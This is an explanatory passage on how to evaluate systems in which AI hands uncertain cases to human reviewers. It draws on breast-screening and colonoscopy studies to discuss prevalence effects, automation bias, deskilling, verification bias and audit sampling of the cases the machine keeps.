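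*Signal detection theory* separates two possible reasons. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer evidence of danger, which can be weak or strong. Dangerous cases give stronger evidence on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. *Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the strength of evidence at which the reviewer starts to flag cases. In the example below, both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the criterion is measured from the harmless average.

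| | d′ | Criterion | Dangerous cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| Stricter criterion | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Worse discrimination | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |

An evaluator who counted only misses couldn't distinguish a strict reviewer from one who is worse at telling cases apart. The strict reviewer could catch more by flagging cases on weaker evidence, while the other needs clearer images, more training or more time.

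A stricter criterion can be sensible when targets are rare. Suppose a shadow is 20 times as likely to appear on a mammogram with cancer as on one without. If half the women screened have cancer, a woman with this shadow has a 95% chance of having it. If only 0.7% have cancer, as in European screening, her chance is about 12%. A reader who recalls every woman above a fixed level of risk should therefore require stronger evidence in ordinary screening. The stricter criterion is a mistake only if it is stricter than the harms of misses and false alarms justify.

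People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. In Wolfe and Van Wert's account, which Kunar summarizes, people both apply a stricter criterion and give up the search more readily. In support, Rich and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look directly at the target. A looser criterion wouldn't help readers find a target in a part of the image they never examined.

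*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pools 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence, usually 2% to 5%, and one near 50%. At low prevalence, people applied a stricter criterion for reporting a target (Hedges' g = 1.80, 95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly differed (0.13, with an interval that includes zero). The shift in criterion was larger when the two prevalences were further apart, and there was no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

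Feedback after every trial increased the shift by 0.97, although the interval is wide (0.08 to 1.86). When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was no target, which may strengthen the habit of answering "no". In some classification experiments without feedback, people instead widened their idea of a category as it became rarer. Caruso and colleagues therefore suspect that laboratory studies with constant feedback overstate the prevalence effect in workplaces, where people seldom learn immediately whether they were right.

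This complicates Berger and colleagues' case for feedback. Reviewers may learn from feedback when to trust a machine, but they may also learn to expect nothing dangerous.

The true shift may be smaller than the pooled figure, because smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects had enough data to include.

### Radiologists in enriched sets

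Two studies compared how radiologists read the same exams in ordinary screening and in a set where half the exams contained cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms with known answers to the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half contained cancer, but the radiologists saw so many other exams that prevalence stayed at about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session. The practice had missed 15 of the 50 cancers in routine work, and all six readers found seven of those 15 in the later session.

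*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 past exams from a Swedish screening program. Half came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Radiologists double-read the set and discussed doubtful exams, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. The table gives the results of both studies, with d′ calculated from the two rates in each row.

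| Study and setting | Cancers caught | Healthy women flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues: routine screening | 70% | 20% | 1.4 |
| Evans and colleagues: 50% cancer | 88% | 27% | 1.8 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues: original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues: 50% cancer, no AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues: 50% cancer, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 |

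In both studies, radiologists caught more cancers in the enriched set. They also flagged more healthy women, although the difference in the American study, by Evans and colleagues, could be due to chance. A looser criterion would have both effects, but it doesn't fully explain either result. If discrimination had stayed the same in the American study, radiologists who caught 88% of the cancers would have flagged about 42% of the healthy women, but they flagged 27%. In the Swedish study, discrimination seems to have worsened in the enriched set.

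Both comparisons changed other things besides prevalence. The readers in Evans and colleagues' enriched session knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the readers less motivated, not more accurate. The Swedish study used different radiologists from those who had first read the exams, and the new readers lacked the earlier images and medical histories that the original readers could see. That may explain the worse discrimination.

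A cleaner experiment would be very hard to run. Evans and colleagues point out that clinicians would notice at once if half their screening exams contained cancer, and that a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal exams.

### What this implies for handed-over cases

When software clears low-risk mammograms, cancer becomes more common among the exams that radiologists still read. In the Norwegian data from Bergan and colleagues, clearing exams with scores of 1 to 7 would raise the share with cancer from 0.9% to 2.7%, and clearing those with scores of 1 to 9 would raise it to 6.7%. The reader studies suggest that radiologists would then catch a larger share of the cancers in the exams they read and raise more false alarms.

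That is an extrapolation in one important respect, because half the cases in both studies' sets were cancer. The meta-analysis found larger shifts with larger differences in prevalence, so ordinary triage, which changes prevalence less, should have a weaker effect.

The change in false alarms could matter more than the change in cancers caught. In the invented screening example, 63 of the 3,000 handed-over exams are from women with cancer. If radiologists shifted fully from the Swedish program's original rates to those in the enriched set without AI, they would catch about 12 more cancers and flag over 900 more healthy women. The real change would probably be much smaller, but the extra cancers caught could still outnumber the few that a triage rule misses, or the extra false alarms could cancel some of those it avoids. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues list this effect as a limitation of simulations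 that reuse old readings, including the one by Larsen and colleagues.

By the same reasoning, radiologists would miss more cancers among exams labeled low-risk. In the MASAI layout, a single radiologist reads the exams left after the software has removed most of the likely cancers. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect someone reading such a list to require stronger evidence before flagging an exam, but their study didn't test such a list.

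A coding agent's approval requests are an extreme case of low prevalence. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and dangerous requests are 20 times as likely to look odd as harmless ones. An odd-looking request then has only about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. A user who approves such requests without much thought will nearly always be right, but the prevalence effect predicts that they will miss a large share of the dangerous ones.

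One study planted dangerous commands among a coding agent's requests, but the rest of the support for this prediction comes from other tasks. Most of the experiments involved searching pictures, and in few of them did the targets appear in less than 1% of cases. Reading a command is a different skill from searching a picture, and a user who wants the agent to finish its work has another reason to approve its requests.

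### What the handover tells the reviewer

A person who receives a case may also learn that the case was difficult for the model, or what the model's answer would have been. Bondi and colleagues varied these two messages separately. Each participant judged 80 photos, 20 under each of four conditions, and was not told that the model had handed over all of them. The right-hand column below is calculated from the study's reported averages.

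| Accuracy | Model's answer hidden | Model's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the model deferred | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred made them more accurate, and showing them its answer made them less accurate. Bondi and colleagues think the deferral message led people to expect a difficult photo and concentrate harder, although they didn't measure effort.

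Without the deferral message, a correct answer from the model raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The gain was smaller because people already tended to agree with the model on photos it had classified correctly.

Based on those two figures, showing the model's answer would neither raise nor lower accuracy if the model were right on about 63% of the handed-over photos. It was right on 58% of all the photos it would hand over, so showing its answer would probably lower accuracy by less than a percentage point in real use. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks or more expert reviewers, so an evaluation should use the screen that reviewers will see.

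*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. It includes overlooking something because the machine didn't mark it. In earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues, people searching mammograms missed many more cancers when the software marked the wrong place or marked nothing.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two forms of this bias. A machine can pull reviewers toward its own balance of misses and false alarms, or it can lead them to make more mistakes of any kind. Their AI used a threshold set for ordinary screening, and it pulled radiologists reading the enriched set back toward ordinary screening results. With its help they flagged far fewer healthy women, but they missed 39 cancers they had found without it, while finding 16 they had previously missed. One reader changed 102 positive judgments to negative after seeing the AI's output, and 32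 of those exams contained cancer. The session with AI always came second, so the comparison can't completely separate the AI's influence from other changes between sessions.

Hiding the machine's doubtful answers can introduce a different error. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians treating acute respiratory failure, in which a patient could have any combination of three conditions. The researchers assumed they had a way to identify potentially harmful predictions, and they withheld those. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed it, possibly because some took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. In this illness, undertreatment may be worse than overtreatment.

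Human colleagues influence each other in a similar way. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 Scottish exams for which the second reader could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves. The researchers found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but they had no data on interval cancers and couldn't tell which second readers had looked at the first opinion.

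One remedy is to show the machine's output only after the reviewer has looked at the case. Kunar tested this with students searching mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer. The students missed fewer cancers when the software's marks appeared after their first look rather than with the image, without raising more false alarms. When they could choose whether to see the marks, they chose to on only 34% of the images. The German "safety net" similarly alerts radiologists only after they have judged an exam unsuspicious.

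Reviewers who expect a second chance may look less carefully the first time. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people examined less of the image before the software's marks appeared than when no marks were coming. To find out whether a second chance has this effect, an evaluator would need to measure the first judgement as well as the final one.

### Loss of skill over time

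Reviewers may also change over months of working with a machine. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* separates *deskilling*, in which people lose an ability they already have, from *never-skilling*, in which learners never gain the ability because AI does the work that would have taught them. It also describes *mis-skilling*, in which people learn to make the same errors as the machine.

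The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that had introduced software to highlight growths. In the three months before the software arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterward, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they performed without the software, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

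Critics offered other explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors more hurried or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. The researchers didn't randomly assign procedures to the two periods, so differences between patients could also have contributed.

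van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the procedure. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is absent or misleading. In a reply published alongside the letter, Budzyń and two coauthors call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

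A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before they used AI and 27.2% afterward. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterward. After adjustment for differences between patients, the share afterward was not clearly higher than before they used AI.

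The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss as large as the Polish one, because the interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The studies also differed in when they measured doctors' unassisted work. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary.

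In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' unassisted detection didn't decline after AI was introduced. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. But doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

These studies are only indirect evidence about handover systems. Colonoscopy software assists with a procedure the doctor still performs, whereas a handover system takes routine cases away completely. Reviewers would keep practicing on hard cases but would no longer see normal ones regularly. Never-skilling may be the greater risk for trainees, who would have fewer chances to learn what ordinary variation looks like. None of the colonoscopy studies tested this.

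Loss of skill would also distort the comparison with people working alone. In the ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Yuichi Mori, a coauthor of both the Polish and Norwegian studies, suggests that doctors in earlier randomized trials that favored AI may have performed worse without AI because they had become used to it. A hospital that measures its human baseline after introducing a handover system could likewise underestimate how well people perform without AI. It should measure unassisted performance beforehand and keep checking it, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend.

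### Measuring reviewers on the real stream

An evaluation should measure reviewers' sensitivity and false alarms on the cases they actually receive, at their usual pace and with the usual messages. Planting cases with known answers reveals misses that would otherwise be found late or never.

Evans and colleagues showed that a working clinic can plant exams among its usual cases. They gave the planted exams fictitious names and histories and kept them out of official records, and no radiologist reported recognizing one during routine work. They suggest using the method for regular audits.

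In a handover system, the evaluator should first run known positives through the handover rule and plant only those it hands to people. Ordinary positives would be too easy on average, so the evaluator would overestimate people's sensitivity.

Planting test exams at a low rate produces results slowly. With 15 misses among 50 planted cancers, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 19% to 44%. Narrowing it to five points on either side would take roughly 320 planted cancers. Each radiologist in the study saw only about eight of the 100 test exams, too few to judge individual performance.

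Planting many more cases would give faster answers, and it might also counteract the prevalence effect. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues on simulated baggage X-rays. Targets appeared in 2% of the images, but the researchers interrupted the search with blocks of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback during those blocks. People then missed no larger share of targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%, but they raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from images without them stayed about the same. Later studies of airport screeners and of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, found that such blocks also improved this ability. The benefit faded within a few dozen images.

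Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets could replace a second reader. When two people read each image, 4% of images contained a target. In the other condition, one person read each real image and spent the time saved on planted targets with feedback, which raised the share of images containing a target to 44%. With simulated tumors, people probably caught more targets under the planted-target method, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and people got no better at telling images with tumors from those without. Chen and Howe advise against a clinical trial of the method. Their participants were mostly students, so trained radiologists might respond differently.

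Planting many cases also changes what the evaluator is measuring. Chen and Howe had to add about 70 planted images for every 100 real ones to reach 44% prevalence, whereas Evans and colleagues raised prevalence only from about 0.3% to 1%. A program that plants enough cases to change its reviewers' criterion has to keep planting them, because the sensitivity it measured applies only while reviewers are seeing the planted cases.

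## The cases nobody checks

An evaluator can use planted cases to measure how well reviewers judge what they receive, but not to find what the machine missed among the cases it kept, because usually nobody looks at those. A hospital or company that runs a handover system therefore collects human verdicts only on the cases its machine flagged as uncertain.

In the invented system described earlier, 100 of 10,000 cases are dangerous. The machine keeps 8,000 cases, including 10 dangerous ones, and hands over 2,000, including 90 dangerous ones. Suppose for now that people judge every handed-over case correctly. Their records list 90 dangerous cases, all of which the machine handed over, so its sensitivity appears to be 90/90, or 100%, when it is actually 90%. If the machine had kept 200 dangerous cases instead of 10, its sensitivity would be only 31%, but the records would be identical and would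 still give 100%.

### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical statisticians call this error *verification bias*. It arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive check, such as a biopsy. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented program that screens 500 people.

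| Imaging result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Disease found | Estimated disease among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, imaging caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal images had a biopsy. A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 assumes that, among patients with the same imaging result, disease is as common in those who had no biopsy as in those who had one. With this correction, imaging caught about 67 of 117 cases, so its sensitivity falls to 57%, while its specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

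The mistake used to be common even in good journals. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Reid, Lachs and Feinstein that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies.

Economists and machine-learning researchers study a related problem, *selective labels*. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court can't observe whether they would have returned if released.

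With verification bias, someone could still find the right answer, since a patient has the disease or doesn't, whether or not a doctor orders a biopsy. With selective labels in the bail sense, an earlier decision prevents the outcome from happening, so no later check can recover it. (Many researchers also use "selective labels" for tests that doctors could have ordered but didn't.) A handover system can have both problems. A radiologist can still read a mammogram that the software cleared. But if a fraud analyst blocks a purchase, or a user refuses to let an agent run a command, nobody learns for certain what would have happened otherwise.

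*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this problem arising when a lending model was tested against loan officers' past decisions. Repayment records showed who was right when the officers had lent money and the model would have refused. But when the officers had refused and the model would have lent, there was no loan to repay. Among 100 such applicants, anywhere from none to all might have defaulted, and narrowing that range requires further assumptions or a trial.

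Lakkaraju and colleagues use a method they call contraction, which avoids part of the problem by using differences in how lenient judges are. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80, and both see similar defendants. A researcher takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, and has the model pick the 10 riskiest to detain. If fewer of the remaining 80 fail to appear than of the strict judge's 80, the model has chosen better than the strict judge. The same comparison would work for fraud analysts who differ in how many purchases they block, but not for purchases that even the most lenient analyst would block.

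### Learning from checked cases

The damage can be worse when developers also train the model on checked cases. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Some patients with heart disease have normal ECGs, and doctors send them for further tests because of symptoms or blood results that the model isn't given.

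| ECG | Patients | Disease among tested patients | Disease among untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 920 (1%) |
| Abnormal | 1,000 | 180 of 900 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Among tested patients, those with normal ECGs appear to be at higher risk than those with abnormal ones, because doctors tested so few people with normal ECGs and were good at picking out the ones at risk. A model trained on tested patients would learn that pattern and wrongly rank untested patients with normal ECGs as higher risk than those with abnormal ones.

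Schubert and colleagues found such a reversal in real data. They trained three models on emergency patients whose doctors had ordered cardiac catheterization, which passes a thin tube into the heart's arteries. The models predicted who would then get a stent or bypass. The researchers measured how often each model ranked a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above one without it, where guessing would give 0.5. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among patients who had the procedure. Among patients who did not have it, they scored 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting death or another major cardiac event within 30 days.

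The two groups had different outcomes, which might explain part of the drop. But a model trained on a type of heart attack that usually shows on an ECG scored 0.71 for the same untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, did worst. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest scores from that model, 34.3% went on to have major events, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores. A handover rule based on that score would clear the patients at greatest risk.

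### Auditing kept cases

The most direct remedy is an *audit sample*, a random selection of kept cases that people check. In the running example, people check all 2,000 handed-over cases and 400 of the 8,000 kept ones (5%). Each audited case represents 20 kept cases. If the auditors find one miss, they estimate 20 misses among all the kept cases, and that the machine's sensitivity is 90/(90 + 20), or 82%.

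That estimate is very uncertain, because with one miss in 400, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from almost zero to about 1.4%. The machine might have missed only the case the auditors found, or it might have missed about 110, so its sensitivity could be from 45% to 99%.

The true number of misses in the example is 10. An audit of 400 has about a 60% chance of including none of them, a 32% chance of including one and a 9% chance of including more. The auditors would therefore estimate zero, 20, or at least 40 misses, and never 10, although their estimates would average 10 over many audits of this size.

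Cronin and Vickers show the same fragility in medical studies. In their imaging example, the corrected sensitivity would be 77% if two of the 40 biopsied patients with normal images had disease, and 87% if only one did. They also re-examined a study of a swab test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have reduced to 70%. Screening programs are designed to have few known misses, and the usual corrections work poorly in that situation.

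Auditors who find no misses in n cases can use the *rule of three*, which puts the upper end of the 95% interval for the miss rate at about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The rule follows because, if the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

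| Audits, all without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Misses possible among 8,000 kept cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 240 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 |

An audit that finds no misses in 400 cases is therefore compatible with 60 misses overall, which would put the machine's sensitivity at 60%. To bound the miss rate at 0.1%, auditors would need to check about 3,000 cases and find no misses. In this example, that is more than the 2,000 cases people were already reading.

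The number of audits needed depends on the bound set on the miss rate, and hardly at all on how many cases the machine keeps. A service that keeps 8 million cases a year also needs about 3,000 audits, fewer than one kept case in 2,000, for a bound of 0.1%. But a miss rate of 0.1% would mean 8,000 misses a year at that scale, so the service may want a tighter bound. A small clinic can combine its audits over many months if neither the software nor the mix of patients changes much during that time.

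The selection also has to be random. Complaints and returning patients bring some kept cases back to attention, but those cases are not typical. In Cronin and Vickers' example, doctors might have chosen the 40 patients with normal images for biopsy because of other worrying signs. Disease would then be more common among those 40 than among the other 360, and the corrected sensitivity of 57% would be too low. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values stay unbiased if its result alone determines who gets the definitive check, but not if other information about the patient also affects that decision.

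### Where to look hardest

Auditors can get more from the same number of checks by concentrating on cases where misses are likely, usually those just inside the machine's threshold. They have to weight each miss they find by the number of kept cases it represents. Suppose that eight of the 10 misses are among the 1,000 kept cases nearest the threshold, and two are among the other 7,000. The table compares four ways to allocate 400 checks. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses.

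| Checks near the threshold and elsewhere | A miss near the threshold counts as | A miss elsewhere counts as | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 350 (same rate everywhere) | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| 200 and 200 | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| 300 and 100 | 3.3 | 70 | 13 |
| 380 and 20 | 2.6 | 350 | 27 |

Splitting the checks evenly reduces the typical error by more than a quarter. Auditors who forgot the weights and multiplied the misses they found by 20 would, on average, estimate 33 misses instead of 10. Moving nearly all the checks to the threshold makes the estimate worse than checking at the same rate everywhere. It could also give false reassurance, since 20 checks elsewhere would nearly always find no misses.

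Weighting works here because the auditors know the sampling rates they chose. When doctors decide whom to test, an analyst has to estimate the rates, and the doctors' reasons may not be recorded. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weights based only on the model's inputs did not prevent the reversed ranking, but weights based on the true chances of being tested, which also depended on information hidden from the model, did.

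*Hidden Tails* (2026) extends the idea to systems where the worst losses matter most. It describes how to calculate the range of severe losses compatible with the outcomes collected so far, then rank further checks by how much each would narrow that range relative to its cost. A group of cases the AI kept could need many checks despite having few suspected misses, if a miss there might be catastrophic.

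### Outcomes that arrive later

Some misses come to light without an audit. Interval cancers are the main example in breast screening, and their advantage is that finding them doesn't require anyone to look at the images again. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, used cancer registries to trace them in a Swiss program. Among 151,233 women screened from 2010 to 2019, the registries showed 268 cancers diagnosed within 24 months of a normal result.

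The researchers could analyze only 119 of these cancers with their AI software, mostly because images from older machines were incompatible with it. Of these, 44 appeared in the first year after screening and 39 in the last six months of the second year. An evaluator who stopped counting after one year would have counted little more than a third of the cancers.

Even two full years of follow-up doesn't give an exact count of missed cancers. A missed cancer that causes no symptoms before the next screening isn't counted as an interval cancer. If radiologists find it at that screening, the program records it as a success. If software clears the woman again, the cancer may go undetected for another two years. A regional registry may also lack the diagnosis of a woman who has moved away. Counting every interval cancer as a miss, however, overstates the errors, because some grew only after the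 screening.

Relying on follow-up also means that the two groups of cases are checked differently. A woman whose exam goes to a radiologist may have further tests and a biopsy, while researchers only wait to see whether disease appears in a woman whom the software clears. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this *differential verification* and warns that a weaker check on negative results can make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. In one study of lung scans, 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive test for a blood clot. For the other 74, researchers relied on finding no evidence of a clot during follow-up, so they could have counted a result as a correct all-clear when the patient had a clot that caused no problems.

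### Comparing people and machine on the same cases

Audits and follow-up measure what the machine missed. To find out whether handing cases over helped, an evaluator also needs to know how people and the machine would each have judged the same cases. A handover system normally records only the judgment of whichever one decided the case.

Leitão and colleagues point out that filling in the missing human verdicts is valid only if cases were sent to people at random. A confidence threshold sends them the hard cases instead. People who are right about 80% of the hard cases may be right about 97% of the easy ones, but their verdicts on hard cases can't show this, however many there are.

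In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues treat this as a problem of cause and effect. Every case has two *potential outcomes*, one if a person decides it and one if the machine does. An outcome is 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. The effect of handing over a case is the person's outcome minus the machine's, which is 1, 0 or −1. An evaluator who had both decisions and the right answer for every case could average these effects over all cases or any group of them.

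The framework's first scenario requires less, because the evaluator can run the machine on handed-over cases too but has no human verdicts on kept ones. The average effect of handing cases over is then people's accuracy on those cases minus the machine's. If people are right about 1,700 of 2,000 handed-over cases and the machine would have been right about 1,500, handing them over raised accuracy on those cases by 10 percentage points.

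Researchers more often report how much the whole system improves on the machine alone, which would be 200 of 10,000 cases, or 2 points. That figure depends on both the number of cases handed over and the benefit per case. Dividing the 2 points by the share of cases handed over, here 20%, gives the 10-point benefit on those cases.

Palomba and colleagues applied this method to several data sets with human labels. For online posts that might contain hate speech, handing posts over improved accuracy by about 2 points when people judged every post and by about 30 when they judged only the tenth that the system ranked highest for handover. For photos of galaxies, handing over more than about 30% of the cases reduced accuracy. For chest X-rays, handing over a fifth of the cases raised accuracy by 26 points for male patients, but the gains for female patients were smaller and could be due to chance.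 None of these figures covers the cases the system kept. Including those would require human verdicts on a random sample of them.

### Just above and just below the threshold

In the framework's second scenario, the machine's verdicts on handed-over cases are also missing. Running the machine on them may be expensive, or its owner may refuse to give those verdicts to an outside auditor. The evaluator can then use a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares cases on either side of the threshold.

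Suppose the machine hands over cases when its confidence is below 75%. Cases at 74% and 76% should be about equally difficult, but people decide the first group and the machine decides the second. If people decide 84% of the cases just below the threshold correctly, and the machine decides 76% of those just above it correctly, handing over improves accuracy at the threshold by about 8 points. The evaluator estimates this gap by fitting a line or curve to the results on each side and measuring the distance between the two lines or curves at the threshold.

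If the gap is positive, moving the threshold to hand over slightly more cases would improve accuracy. If it is negative, people are getting too many cases. When only accuracy matters, the gap should be zero at the best threshold. When reviews have a cost, the earlier cost rule implies that the gap should equal the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. For instance, if a mistake costs as much as 20 reviews, the gap should be 5 points.

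Palomba and colleagues tested this on simulated data. The gap was −36 points when the machine kept 20% of the cases and +49 points when it kept 60%. The system was most accurate between those settings, as expected.

The result applies only near the threshold because people and the machine decide similar cases only there. People give no verdicts on cases where the machine is 99% confident, and the machine gives none where it is 40% confident. People might improve accuracy by 8 points at the threshold but reduce it by 2 points on the machine's most confident cases. If several sites use the same machine and similar reviewers but different thresholds, an evaluator may be able to estimate the effect for cases between those thresholds, given further assumptions.

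Even near the threshold, the comparison depends on three conditions:

- Without the handover, neither people's accuracy nor the machine's would jump at the threshold. People's accuracy might jump if they try harder on cases they know the machine doubted. Bondi and colleagues' wildlife experiment suggests that this can happen.
- Nobody can push cases across the threshold. A clinic that learned how to get its patients a human reading, for example, would make the two sides different.
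- The verdict on one case doesn't depend on where the others go. This fails if a long queue makes reviewers hurry.

Evaluators can look for warning signs, such as scores piling up on one side of the threshold, a sudden change in patients' ages at the threshold, or an apparent effect at a made-up threshold where no handoff occurs. These tests can cast doubt on the first condition but can't prove that it holds. The galaxy data failed some of them because most of the scores were bunched around one value. The method also needs many cases close to the threshold. In the real data sets, most of the estimated gaps were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

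The evaluator also needs the right answers for cases on both sides of the threshold. The data sets included those answers, but a working system usually has none for the cases it keeps. The threshold comparison therefore still requires an audit, although it can limit the audit to a narrow band of cases.

### Confident errors

A *confident error* is a wrong answer that the machine gives a high confidence score. No practical threshold would catch it, because one strict enough to do so would send nearly every case to a person. Comparing cases near the threshold won't reveal it either.

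Subelack and colleagues used ProFound AI, which scores each mammogram from 0 to 100 for confidence that cancer is present. Of the 119 interval cancers in their study, 39, or about a third, scored below 10, which amounts to a confident all-clear. A program that cleared every exam scoring below 10 would have cleared all 39, and one with a cutoff of 5 would still have cleared 18.

But people would probably have caught very few of these. Three radiologists later read the 119 mammograms mixed with 90 normal ones, without knowing where any cancer was. They would have ordered further investigation for only two of the 39 women with scores below 10. Passing the other 37 exams to radiologists would have added work and probably found nothing. Confident errors are a reason to hand over more cases only where people would have done better. An evaluator can learn that only by having people judge some of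 the cases where the machine's confidence was high.

Some systems don't rely on the model's confidence for their most dangerous cases. Codex asks for approval before it acts outside its sandbox, even when the model is sure the action is safe. Such a rule can catch a confident error that would lead to an action outside the sandbox, but not an error inside it.

Confident errors may also come in bursts, for example when a scanner develops a fault or a new kind of attack appears. The rule of three assumes a steady rate, so 3,000 clean audits spread over a year can't rule out a single week with a much higher miss rate. Each week contributes only about 58 audits, and even if all of them were clean, that week's miss rate could still have been as high as 5%.

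### When the auditor is wrong

All these methods need a standard of truth, which is often another person's opinion. When Subelack and colleagues' radiologists reread the exams for the 119 interval cancers, they found nothing they would have acted on in 82 (69%). An audit that relied on rereading would count those 82 exams as correct all-clears, although doctors diagnosed cancer in all of these women within two years.

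That is a fault if the evaluator wants to know how many cancers the program misses, but the radiologist's verdict is a reasonable standard for judging whether the program does worse than a radiologist would have done. A random sample of 3,000 of the Norwegian exams with scores from 1 to 5 would include about three women with cancer. Radiologists found only about a quarter of the cancers among all the exams with those scores, so an audit of 3,000 would be expected to find fewer than one.

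When auditors miss dangerous cases, one estimate can stay correct while another becomes too high. Suppose that reviewers in the running example catch 80% of dangerous cases, and that equally good auditors check every case the machine kept. The reviewers find 72 of the 90 dangerous cases they receive, and the auditors find eight of the 10 that the machine kept. The machine's estimated sensitivity is 72/80, or 90%, which is correct because people missed the same share of both groups. The whole system also appears to have caught 72 of 80 dangerous cases, but it actually caught 72 of 100, because the 20 that people missed were never recorded as dangerous.

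False alarms distort a small audit even more. If auditors wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases, they will report about 20 false misses among 400 kept cases. Multiplying by 20 then gives an estimate of 400 misses in a group that really contains 10. Each reported miss therefore needs a stronger check, such as a biopsy or an expert panel, before anyone scales it up.

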